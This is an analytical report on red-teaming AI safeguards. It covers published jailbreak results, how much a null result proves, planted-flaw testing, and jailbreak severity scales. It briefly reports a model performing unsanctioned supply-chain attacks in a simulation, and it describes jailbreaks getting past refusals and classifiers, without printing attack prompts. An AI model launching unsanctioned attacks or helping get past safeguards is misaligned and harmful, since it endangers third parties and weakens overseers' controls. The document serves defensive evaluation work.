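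Open-weight models are the hardest to protect. Anyone who downloads one can switch off its external classifiers and easily remove its training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people are running. AISI could break such models much faster than well-defended closed ones, but it broke some closed models just as quickly. The developer of a poorly defended closed model can still improve it after the test.

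Some researchers had expected this problem to shrink as models became more intelligent, because a smarter model might recognise what an attacker was trying to do. AISI and Gray Swan tested this idea with data from their 2025 Agent Security Challenge, a public competition to attack models in many different situations. For each model, AISI compared the success rate of selected attacks with the model's score on GPQA, a standard test of AI capability.

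More capable models were slightly more robust, but differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). GPQA is an imperfect measure of capability, as Davies acknowledged, and averaging over many kinds of attack could hide a stronger relationship in one domain. Even so, a developer has little reason to assume that its next model will be safer just because it is more capable.

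A more capable model can be easier to attack if its safeguards do not improve with it. AISI gives the example of a conversation that the main model can interpret but a weaker monitoring model cannot. AISI attributes better protection to deliberate investment, and Davies contrasted the small effect of capability with the 40-fold difference that targeted work had produced.

AISI does not expect such work to prevent all misuse. Building a model with any given capability gets cheaper over time, so eventually someone will offer that capability without good safeguards. But strong protection on the leading models can delay this, and AISI argues that the delay gives governments and companies time to prepare. On this view, a safeguard that will eventually fail can still be worth having if they use that time.

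### What testers found in 2026

In May 2026, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that AISI's red team had broken the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, getting it to provide hacking tips. The article did not report whether the method worked across many requests, so the result may have been narrower than the universal jailbreaks in the Trends Report.

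Six hours is much longer than the ten minutes Davies had given for harmful requests outside biology, but the two figures are not directly comparable because he did not name the model or single out hacking. The longer time does fit with what OpenAI was doing then. In February 2026 the company released the first model it treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity, and it said in September that it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since.

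The drop from seven hours to six does not show that safeguards had stopped improving, because the domains were different and AISI's attacks had also improved. The reporter watched four AISI experts use a custom algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts to an unnamed model until it gave instructions for making anthrax. In February, AISI had announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks.

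Also in May, FAR.AI broke DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards with three attacks, although the model had refused every harmful request the testers made directly. According to *Security Stress Test*, one of the attacks, a public jailbreak, would take someone about 15 minutes to use, and the other two would take 45 and 150 minutes to develop. The jailbroken model remained almost as good at biology, chemistry and coding as before.

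AISI found in July that two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An attacker who cannot jailbreak the best closed model could therefore use an open one that is only a few months behind. AISI and CAISI also jointly assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability.

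One possible defence for open models is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the models never learn it. The Trends Report described early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities. In October 2026, AISI reported a test of this approach on open-weight models that work with proteins. The filtering was effective and selective, but it might not survive further training by someone who downloaded the model.

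For OpenAI's most capable models, the main public evidence about safeguards now comes from the company and private testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its September launch, describes a large internal search for jailbreaks. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, or about 23 years on a single chip. That estimate excludes the computing used by the models doing the attacking.

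OpenAI's red team could read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. Previously reported jailbreaks for cyber requests no longer produced a working exploit on the company's benchmark.

Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked Astra's safeguards. They could see which layer had blocked an attempt, though they had less inside information than OpenAI's own team. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and the company then checked how much the attack had damaged the model's abilities. None of the four found a qualifying jailbreak. OpenAI's account does not name them or say how many hours they spent, which makes this result hard to compare with AISI's.

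SecureBio tested how the biological safeguards handled ordinary requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also answered fewer of the harmless ones, 95.3% compared with 99%. About one in six of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused still got an answer without a jailbreak. SecureBio had noted about GPT-5.6 Sol that such answers vary a lot in risk.

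AISI tested Astra too, but for other purposes. The same OpenAI system card includes AISI's work on alignment and on how well people can monitor the model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a pre-release test with the cyber classifiers turned off so that AISI could see what the model would attempt if nothing stopped it. For AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, the testers again disabled the cyber safeguards, and they warned that the results did not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in the public product.

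None of these tests measures how hard Astra is to jailbreak, although a headline about AISI testing it before release could easily give that impression.

Gray Swan publishes results for named models much more regularly. Its tracker covers chemical and biological misuse of 54 models. The company collects attacks through public competitions and keeps its benchmark questions private. In its November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% succeeded against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest.

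In Gray Swan's latest figures, attempts to get biological help from GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon succeeded slightly more often than attempts to get chemical help. Davies and FAR.AI had both found biology better defended than other domains. The disagreement with Gray Swan's figures may come from the choice of questions, or from counting single answers instead of universal jailbreaks. Chemical safeguards may also have caught up.

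The main published results that give some indication of the attackers' effort are these:

| Date | Model | Tester | Domain | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Four unnamed public models | AISI | Mixed harmful requests | Basic attacks, five tries per question | Almost every question answered at least once |
| May to August 2025 | ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | AISI | Biological | About three months, with inside access | Universal jailbreaks and more than a dozen reports |
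| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | CAISI | Hijacking a user's agent | Two software flaws combined with an AI attack | Worked about half the time |
| December 2025 (report) | Unnamed older model | AISI | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak |
| December 2025 (report) | Unnamed model released six months later | AISI | Biological | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| May 2026 (report) | OpenAI's newest chatbot | AISI | Hacking | About 6 hours | Safeguards broken |
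| May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, cyber, terrorism | 15 to 150 minutes | 98% to 100% success |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Four private organisations | Requests that OpenAI prohibits, including cyber | Hours not given | No qualifying jailbreak |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gray Swan | Chemical and biological | One attempt | 1.4% and 2.9% chance of a break |

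### Many fixes, but no launch stopped by an institute

Developers often fixed the vulnerabilities the institutes found. OpenAI's fixes in 2025 are the best-documented example, and Davies told the New York Times that companies generally try to fix the problems and then report back to his team. Neither he nor the newspaper described a specific fix for the six-hour jailbreak. The two models in the Trends Report are unidentified, so readers cannot look up what changed in them.

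FAR.AI attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official interface, where the company could still add filters. But DeepSeek had already released the model's weights, so no fix would reach the copies people had downloaded. For an open-weight model, testing has to come before release if the developer is going to act on the result.

None of these published accounts describes an institute's safeguard test delaying or stopping a launch. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but it cited its own assessment of the model's cyber capability and the need for stronger protections. Anthropic decided in April 2026 not to release its Mythos model to the public because it feared what the model could do to computer networks. AISI had access to that model and published its findings six days after the announcement. The US order against Fable 5 in June followed a discovery that Amazon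 researchers made after the launch.

A company may have quietly moved a launch date because of an institute's findings. But AISI could not have required a delay, because it has no regulatory power and the companies cooperate voluntarily.

AISI's results also show why a simple pass condition would not have worked. Every system that AISI reported on in 2025 would have failed if passing had required that testers find no universal jailbreak, however long they spent. A condition based on effort would have separated the systems. If the requirement had been that a universal jailbreak in biology take at least five hours of expert work, the newer model in the Trends Report would have passed, while a model jailbroken in 30 minutes would have failed.

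### Gaps in the public record

AISI does not name the models in its results, so a hospital or software company choosing between two products cannot tell which one took 30 minutes to break and which took five hours. The developer of the weaker model also faces little public pressure to improve it. AISI says it wants to illustrate trends, not compare developers, and anonymity may make companies more willing to give it access. In 2026, the New York Times also withheld the name of the model that gave the anthrax instructions, for safety reasons. Safety is a sensible reason to withhold a name while the jailbreak still works, but a much less persuasive one once the developer has fixed it.

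AISI has studied more than 30 systems but has published times for only a handful of jailbreaks, and it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the examples in the Trends Report are typical. AISI may have chosen the 40-fold comparison because it was unusually clear, in which case the average improvement would be smaller.

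The American side has published less, perhaps partly because it has less money. The British government has backed AISI with £360 million since 2023, while CAISI is due to receive about $10 million in 2026. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic said it was working more closely with the US government on testing before release. More testing will not necessarily add to the public record, because neither the company nor the government has to publish the results.

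Results are difficult to compare over time, even when they are public. AISI measured compliance within five tries in 2024 and expert hours in 2025. Davies called time "a pretty rough metric" and said his team was working on better ones. AISI also grew from just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to roughly 100 employees two years later, and Davies said his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A safeguard could become twice as strong without any change in the published time if AISI's testers also became twice as fast.

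An institute could deal with part of this problem by running a fixed set of old attacks on every new model while it searches for new ones. OpenAI already does this privately with jailbreaks from earlier tests. If an independent tester published the results for named models, readers could see which developers had fixed known weaknesses and whether those weaknesses came back. The tester would have to keep the attacks secret from the developers.

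## What it shows when testers find no way through

Four outside organisations attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no qualifying jailbreak. The safeguards may have been strong, or the testers may have been weak, unlucky or short of time. Even if the testers were excellent, statistics limit how much a null result can prove.

### The bound after a clean test

Suppose every attempt to break a safeguard has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still plausible after *n* failures, statisticians usually take the value that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

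> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 1,000 attempts without a break, testers can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is at most about 0.3%, which is 3 divided by the number of attempts. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

FAR.AI's random search fits this formula unusually well because a program picked the 1,000 attack combinations. None of them was a universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5, so universal jailbreaks should make up at most about 0.3% of the whole pool. But the pool has more than 100 million combinations, so 300,000 or more could still be universal jailbreaks, even if the graders missed none.

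Medicine uses the same rule for side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require it when a drug trial has found no cases of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers in any such trial looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions are also good to ask about a red team.

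Red teams more often report hours than attempts. If breaks come at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Setting this to 5% gives a similar bound:

> *r* ≈ 3/*T*

Suppose testers spend 3,000 hours on a model and find nothing. The true rate of breaks could still be 3 in 3,000 hours, or one per 1,000 hours. If real attackers then spend a total of 100,000 hours on the model, they could find 100 breaks. To support a claim that attackers would find at most one, testers would need to spend 300,000 hours and find none. That is about 150 people working full time for a year.

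Even that is a fairly weak claim. If attackers find one break per 100,000 hours on average, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one in any 100,000 hours. To show that this chance is below 5%, testers would need to spend almost six million hours without finding a break.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, studied the same problem for software in aircraft and power stations. They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for some time without failing should expect a 50% chance that it fails within the same amount of time again. In general, after *T* hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). A model that lasted through 3,000 hours of testing would have about a 3% chance of lasting another 100,000.

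Aircraft regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no feasible amount of testing could show this. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they found that faster computers had made very long tests practical. But once a test is long enough, doubts about the test itself matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. Automated red teaming could have the same problem. Software might run the equivalent of 300,000 hours of attacks, but if its grader cannot recognise a certain kind of break, running it longer will not reveal it.

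A clean result is still useful evidence. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much can be learned if a model answers none of 520 harmful prompts, the size of a widely used public benchmark. That result shifts the odds by about 14 to 1 towards the model giving harmful answers 0.5% of the time rather than 1%, but by only 1.3 to 1 towards a rate of 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A benchmark of this size is therefore useful for common harms but provides almost no evidence about rare ones, and the catastrophic kinds of misuse may well be rare.

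### Two trials of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic published the results of two large trials of its Constitutional Classifiers in early 2025, and the first lasted roughly as long as the worked example. The two trials tested different systems:

| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Two months | 3 to 10 February 2025 |
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Updated version, meant to block far fewer harmless requests |
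| Target | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Top prize | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Anthropic chose 405 of 800 applicants for the private bounty, including academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Participants knew how the system worked. They had to get all ten answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. For most of the programme, they could try once more after learning which answers had passed.

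They submitted 113 reports, and none met this standard. Anthropic estimated the effort from usage logs and participants' own accounts of their hours. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417, though Anthropic warned that people may have overstated their hours. With the central estimate, the bound would fall from 100 to 64 breaks per 100,000 hours of attacks.

The null result also depended on what Anthropic counted as a break. Nine reports answered at least seven of the ten questions, so a pass mark of seven would have produced nine breaks instead of none. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Anthropic had looked only for a single universal jailbreak, because a method that unlocks some of the questions would also show a worrying gap. Anthropic responded to a similar concern in its paper, saying that the best reports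 had mostly exploited the grading and that many of their answers were much less helpful than their scores suggested. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five questions.

One report at first appeared to contain answers to all ten. Anthropic found that a programming error had let some text reach the user after the output classifier flagged it, and excluded the report because the classifier had worked. That exclusion is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a release test should count the report as a break, because the attacker gets the answers whichever part of the product failed.

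In the public demonstration, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline one, because the method needed substantial changes for some questions. If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it would have had a second null result.

Two features made the demonstration easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automated grader whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious users and fixed the weaknesses.

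If the updated system had been as strong as the prototype, the earlier 3,000 hours without a break would have been consistent with up to 3.7 breaks in the demonstration's 3,700 hours, and one or two is well within that limit. Anyone surprised by the February jailbreak had probably read too much into the earlier result.

Anthropic has since repeated the exercise with newer systems. In January 2026, it reported that testers had spent about 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts on the classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, again without finding a universal jailbreak. They found only one "high-risk" vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions. Other testers had found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on a system of the older design.

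The lower rate suggests an improvement but does not prove one. At the old rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance. Testers also spent fewer hours without finding a universal jailbreak than in the private bounty, so the upper bound on the rate of universal jailbreaks is weaker, at about 170 per 100,000 hours.

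### Why testers' hours and attackers' hours differ

All these bounds treat an hour of testing as equal to an hour of attacking. Anthropic's own results show how wrong this can be. In its bounty on a system that came between the older design and the newest one, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty then found several, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty's null result was a poor guide to what these experts could do, even though it accurately reflected what the participants could do.

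How much the total hours show also depends on how many people shared them. In the private bounty, the average active participant spent between 16 and 26 hours, depending on the estimate of the total. Testers later broke a system of the same design, with thresholds that blocked far fewer harmless requests, and the four universal jailbreaks took an average of 27 hours each. One tester took 100 hours to break another design. If a break needs that much continuous work, ten people working 100 hours each might find one that a hundred people working ten hours each could miss.

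Kaur also argues that someone who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one after seeing how the last one failed, has carried out one trial, because the attempts depend on each other. For a second trial, somebody else has to start from scratch. Applying the 3/*n* rule to Anthropic's 198,000 attempts would therefore be a mistake. In the private bounty, a safer choice for *n* is the 183 active participants. With that choice, at most about 1.6% of similar people, giving similar effort, could find a universal jailbreak, so a thousand more of them could include 16 who succeed.

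Fixed lists of prompts have the same problem on a smaller scale, because people often write many prompts from one template. If a benchmark has 520 prompts in groups of 25, and the results within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, it carries about as much information as 150 independent prompts.

The rate of breaks also changes as attackers learn. All four successes in the seven-day public demonstration came in the last two days, which would happen less than 1% of the time if breaks came at a constant rate. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in more effort, and the levels took time to work through. Still, people were probably getting better at attacking the system. A test that stops while its testers are still improving will understate what attackers can eventually do.

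New attack methods can make past hours of testing almost irrelevant. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated attack that produced universal jailbreaks against defences that had survived thousands of hours of human testing.

If testers find a break after 2,000 hours and the developer repairs it, the developer cannot simply add the next 1,000 clean hours to the earlier ones, because the repair may have introduced a new weakness. Littlewood and Strigini argue that confidence in a repaired system has to come mainly from a long run without failures since the last repair. They also found that later repairs improve reliability less than early ones. In one military command system, testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold, because the early repairs had removed the faults that appeared most often.

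The rare faults that remain after testing are usually tolerable in ordinary software. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of use. But an attacker looks for rare faults and can trigger one at will after finding it.

The first break also matters more than the total number, because people can share it. According to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company has since May 2025 accepted reports of universal jailbreaks found on social media and other public platforms. For a release decision, it is therefore useful to ask how long the model will probably last before someone publishes the first break, and how quickly the developer will close it.

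### The case for trusting expert testers

Testers are often more skilled than the threat actor and have help that no attacker would get, so the hours they spend without finding a jailbreak should give a cautious lower bound on the time an attacker would need. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind gives its red team extra advantages because a real attacker might put in much more effort. Anthropic similarly described its bounty rules as conservative because participants received feedback that a novice could not get.

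The reply can make the claim in the worked example hold. If one hour of expert testing equals 100 hours of work by a novice, 3,000 expert hours without a break equal 300,000 novice hours, which is the number needed to claim at most one break in 100,000 hours. But nobody has measured that factor of 100, and the claim depends on it. If the true factor is ten, novices could still find ten breaks in 100,000 hours.

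A developer could estimate the factor by giving novices and experts the same weak system and comparing how long they take. Until somebody does, extra access is a good reason to think that a null result covers novices who work alone, but not that it covers well-funded specialists, who may have better tools than the testers.

### Combining a null result with what people already knew

The 3/*T* bound doesn't use what people knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation starts from that knowledge and updates it with the test result. Here a "flaw" means a universal jailbreak that the threat actor could find within the budget and time set in the requirement. Without that limit, almost every model would have a flaw.

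Suppose that a model is 90% likely to have a flaw before the test, and that testers find a flaw 80% of the time when one exists. Out of 100 such models, 90 have a flaw. The testers find it in 72 of them and miss it in 18. They also find nothing in the ten models that have no flaw, which makes 28 null results. Since 18 of those 28 models have a flaw, a model is still about 64% likely to have one after a null result.

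> 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1) ≈ 0.64

The answer depends heavily on both inputs. This table gives the chance that a flaw remains after a null result:

| Chance of a flaw before the test | Testers find 50% of flaws | Testers find 80% | Testers find 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 17% | 5% |
| 90% | 82% | 64% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 83% |

There are grounds for a starting figure as high as 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for someone with no other information. After *n* successes in *n* tries, the chance that the next try succeeds is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight successes out of eight would give 90%, and Davies said that AISI had jailbroken every model it had tried. But AISI's experts needed hours to break the strongest models, so the chance that a novice could find a flaw in one of them should be lower.

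Kaur's method for setting a pass condition fits this calculation well. If the developer judges that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, it should release only when the odds of a flaw are below 1 to 100. In the example the odds start at 9 to 1, and each time a team that finds 80% of flaws finds none, they fall by a factor of five. After one such test they are 1.8 to 1, and they fall below 1 to 100 only after five independent teams have each found nothing.

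Truly independent teams are hard to find. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate groups wrote programs for the same task, and the programs tended to fail on the same inputs because some inputs are hard for everyone. Red teams that read the same papers and try the same public attacks will probably miss the same flaws, so a second null result adds less evidence than the first. A developer would probably learn more from a second team that works differently, such as one that uses automated search if the first worked by hand.

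### Planting known flaws

The 80% figure in the example is invented, and the true figure for real red teams is almost always unknown. Kaur argues that a null result cannot be weighed without it, and recommends measuring it with a positive control, a model that testers ought to be able to break. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build suitable models, but almost none report how often their testers break them.

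*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a similar technique for software, in which a company can put flaws into its own program to see what share its security testers find. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), researchers used this technique to measure AI agents. They hid nine different flaws in a program of about 550 lines, added harmless code that looked dangerous, and counted how many flaws the agents found.

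Another method from software estimates how many flaws remain by comparing what two teams find. Suppose one team finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four are the same. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws, so its eight are probably about 40% of a total of 20. The teams found 14 different flaws between them, so around six remain. This is useful when testers find many narrow jailbreaks, but if both teams find nothing, there is no overlap to measure and somebody has to plant flaws instead.

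For AI safeguards, a developer could make several copies of the system, undo one earlier jailbreak fix in each, and mix these copies with the version it plans to release. The testers would attack all of them without knowing which was which. No developer or institute appears to have published such a trial.

In Anthropic's private bounty, the programming error that let text through became an accidental test of whether participants could find a real weakness nobody had told them about. One of the 113 reports used it to get what looked like a full set of answers. It is encouraging that the group found the error, but if that one participant had not joined, Anthropic might have finished the trial without learning about it.

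Testing with a single planted flaw gives little information about the detection rate, and even ten give only a rough estimate. If testers find eight out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from 44% to 97%. In the example that starts with a 90% chance of a flaw, the chance that one remains after testers find nothing would then be between 18% and 83%. Developers and institutes could narrow this range by pooling results from many tests of the same team.

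Testers should also attack a version that the developer and an outside reviewer agree is good enough. Kaur compares two hypothetical teams that both break 90% of unsafe models. One team also breaks 10% of acceptable models, so its failure to break a model shifts the odds by 9 to 1 in the model's favour. The other breaks 85% of acceptable models, so its failure mostly reflects luck and shifts the odds by only 1.5 to 1. Safeguard testers could easily resemble the second team, because specialists may be able to break a system that is quite adequate against novices.

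Planted flaws will probably make testers look better than they are. A developer can plant only the kinds of flaw it already knows about, and experienced testers are likely to know about them too. The developer should therefore treat the share of planted flaws that testers find as an upper limit on the share of real flaws they would find. If testers miss half of the planted flaws, the developer should assume that they miss more than half of the real ones.

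## What it shows when testers find a way through

A successful attack leaves less to estimate than a null result because it proves that at least one way past the safeguards exists. Whether the model failed the test still depends on what the developer promised. In the worked example, the developer promised that a person with a science degree and $30,000 could not get sustained help with a pathogen. The developer may still have met that requirement if a professional red-teamer spends 300 hours on a jailbreak that gets one answer available in any textbook, but almost certainly hasn't if the same red-teamer finds a universal jailbreak in an afternoon.

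Most real findings fall in between, including the one behind the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5. That dispute prompted Anthropic to propose a common way of grading jailbreaks.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as making ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are routine for authorized security professionals, but Anthropic blocks these too because it can't yet reliably limit them to those professionals. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to help defenders. Benign uses include debugging and installing security patches.

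Anthropic blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones as a safety margin. A request therefore has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who makes a dangerous request look only somewhat safer will usually still fail.

A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do something specific that the developer really wanted to prevent. Anthropic considers most of these to be of low to moderate severity, because the attacker can't do much else with them. Universal jailbreaks are the most serious.

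The margin makes a simple count of jailbreaks misleading. A developer with no margin would have no minor jailbreaks. If a developer widens its margin, testers have more blocks to get around, and the number of reported jailbreaks may rise even though it has become harder to get answers to dangerous requests.

But the developer also decides where the margin ends, and it has an obvious reason to place an embarrassing finding inside it. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor, which may well have been right. In a release test, though, an outside expert should sort the test requests into harmless and harmful before anyone attacks the model, so that nobody has to argue about the boundary afterwards.

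Minor jailbreaks also need a follow-up, because a tester may have chosen a harmless example out of caution and the same method might work on something worse. The developer can try the method on requests from the prohibited and high-risk categories. It should also check whether the flaw can be combined with others, as CAISI did with two flaws in ChatGPT agent that had looked harmless separately.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

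Anthropic published its draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026. It is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest cyber models for defence. Graders score each jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores low | What scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Existing tools can do the same | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
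| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the known technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter who keeps it secret | A technique that is already public |

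The sum of the scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic's example of CJS-4 is a publicly shared prompt that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and its example of CJS-0 is a harmless demonstration of a database attack from common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

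Each level should be several times more serious than the one below. If the multiple were five, one CJS-4 jailbreak would be as serious as 125 CJS-1 jailbreaks, so we would learn very little from the average grade of a developer's jailbreaks.

Capability gain matters more than the other axes because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0, however universal or public it is. The score also falls if the model mixes good results with bad ones and only an expert could tell them apart, since the attacker would still need the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

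Reviewers may raise the calculated level but never lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: a single answer is dangerous enough by itself, a fix is unlikely to come soon, or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

This rule makes it harder for a developer to downplay a finding after scoring it, but the developer can still choose low scores initially. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the scale and want similar ones for other catastrophic risks. They also propose an appeals process with an independent expert. If a developer overrides the expert, they want its leadership to sign off on the decision and the company to include it in published statistics. This wouldn't stop a developer from regularly marking down its jailbreaks, but it would make the practice public.

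The draft's treatment of discoverability fits badly with tests before release. Hired testers normally keep their findings secret, and that alone can bring the score to zero, even if they found a technique in only two hours. Elsewhere, the draft gives full marks to techniques so easy to find that they might as well be public, so graders would have to decide which rule applies. For a release test, the hours testers needed are a better measure than whether they kept quiet afterwards. Secrecy can also end suddenly, because dissatisfied researchers sometimes publish what they found, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave note.

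Capability gain also gives its highest scores to jailbreaks that help experts. This makes some sense for cyberattacks, where novices already have plenty of public tools. In biology, developers worry a lot about novices, and an answer that teaches an expert nothing could get a beginner past the step where the project would have failed. People without much technical training are also interested in jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons. A scale for biological jailbreaks would therefore have to measure uplift for the threat actor named in the requirement.

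### Log4Shell, then and now

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of other programs contain, and attackers could use it to run their own code on other people's servers. In Anthropic's example, the same jailbreak would have given an attacker substantial uplift in December 2021 but would give none today.

With invented scores, and assuming that all four axes run from 0 to 4 as capability gain does, the calculation might look like this:

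| Case | Capability gain | Breadth | Ease of weaponization | Discoverability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021, technique kept secret | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| December 2021, technique posted online | 4 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Today, technique posted online | 0 | not scored | not scored | not scored | 0 |

The model does the same thing in all three cases. Breadth scores zero in December 2021 because this jailbreak exposes only one vulnerability. Posting the technique online adds four points to the score without any change to the model. Today the scoring stops at capability gain.

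The secret version scores only 7 of 16 points, although it gives an attacker a way into servers around the world. A public trick that helps an attacker only slightly could score 12 (1 + 3 + 4 + 4). Anthropic's reviewers could correct this by raising the level, so the grade for the most dangerous single answers depends more on their judgement than on the arithmetic.

The zero for the present-day case is right if the jailbreak only works for finding Log4Shell. But testers have good reason to demonstrate a jailbreak on an old, harmless target, and the same method might also work on flaws that no other tool can find. Graders should try the method on some of those flaws before they give a zero.

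### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system grades them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. These three measures closely match the first three axes of Anthropic's draft.

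The clearest change is in who backs the scale. Anthropic began with its Glasswing partners, while the Forum's members also include OpenAI. If the big developers all use one scale, a "high" rating should mean roughly the same thing at each company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained in August that one developer might have little interest in a finding that another put in its top category.

The companies being graded would still own the scale. In *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a response to Anthropic's proposal, Resilient Cyber objects that such a scale will have the same credibility problem as one that software vendors wrote for their own flaws. It suggests giving the scale to a more neutral organization such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security standards and is already developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities.

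CVSS has also worked poorly as a basis for decisions. US federal agencies used its scores for years to set repair deadlines, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. Resilient Cyber cites research in which choosing what to fix by score alone was no better than choosing at random. A newer system that predicts which flaws attackers will exploit covered the same risk with about an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the CVSS-based deadlines with a method that considers more of the context.

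The same jailbreak technique is far more dangerous against an agent that can change a company's live systems than against a customer service chatbot, and Resilient Cyber wants future scales to reflect this. Unlike most software vendors, AI developers can search their own conversation logs to see whether anyone has already used the technique.

### Tests that nobody can pass and tests that nobody can fail

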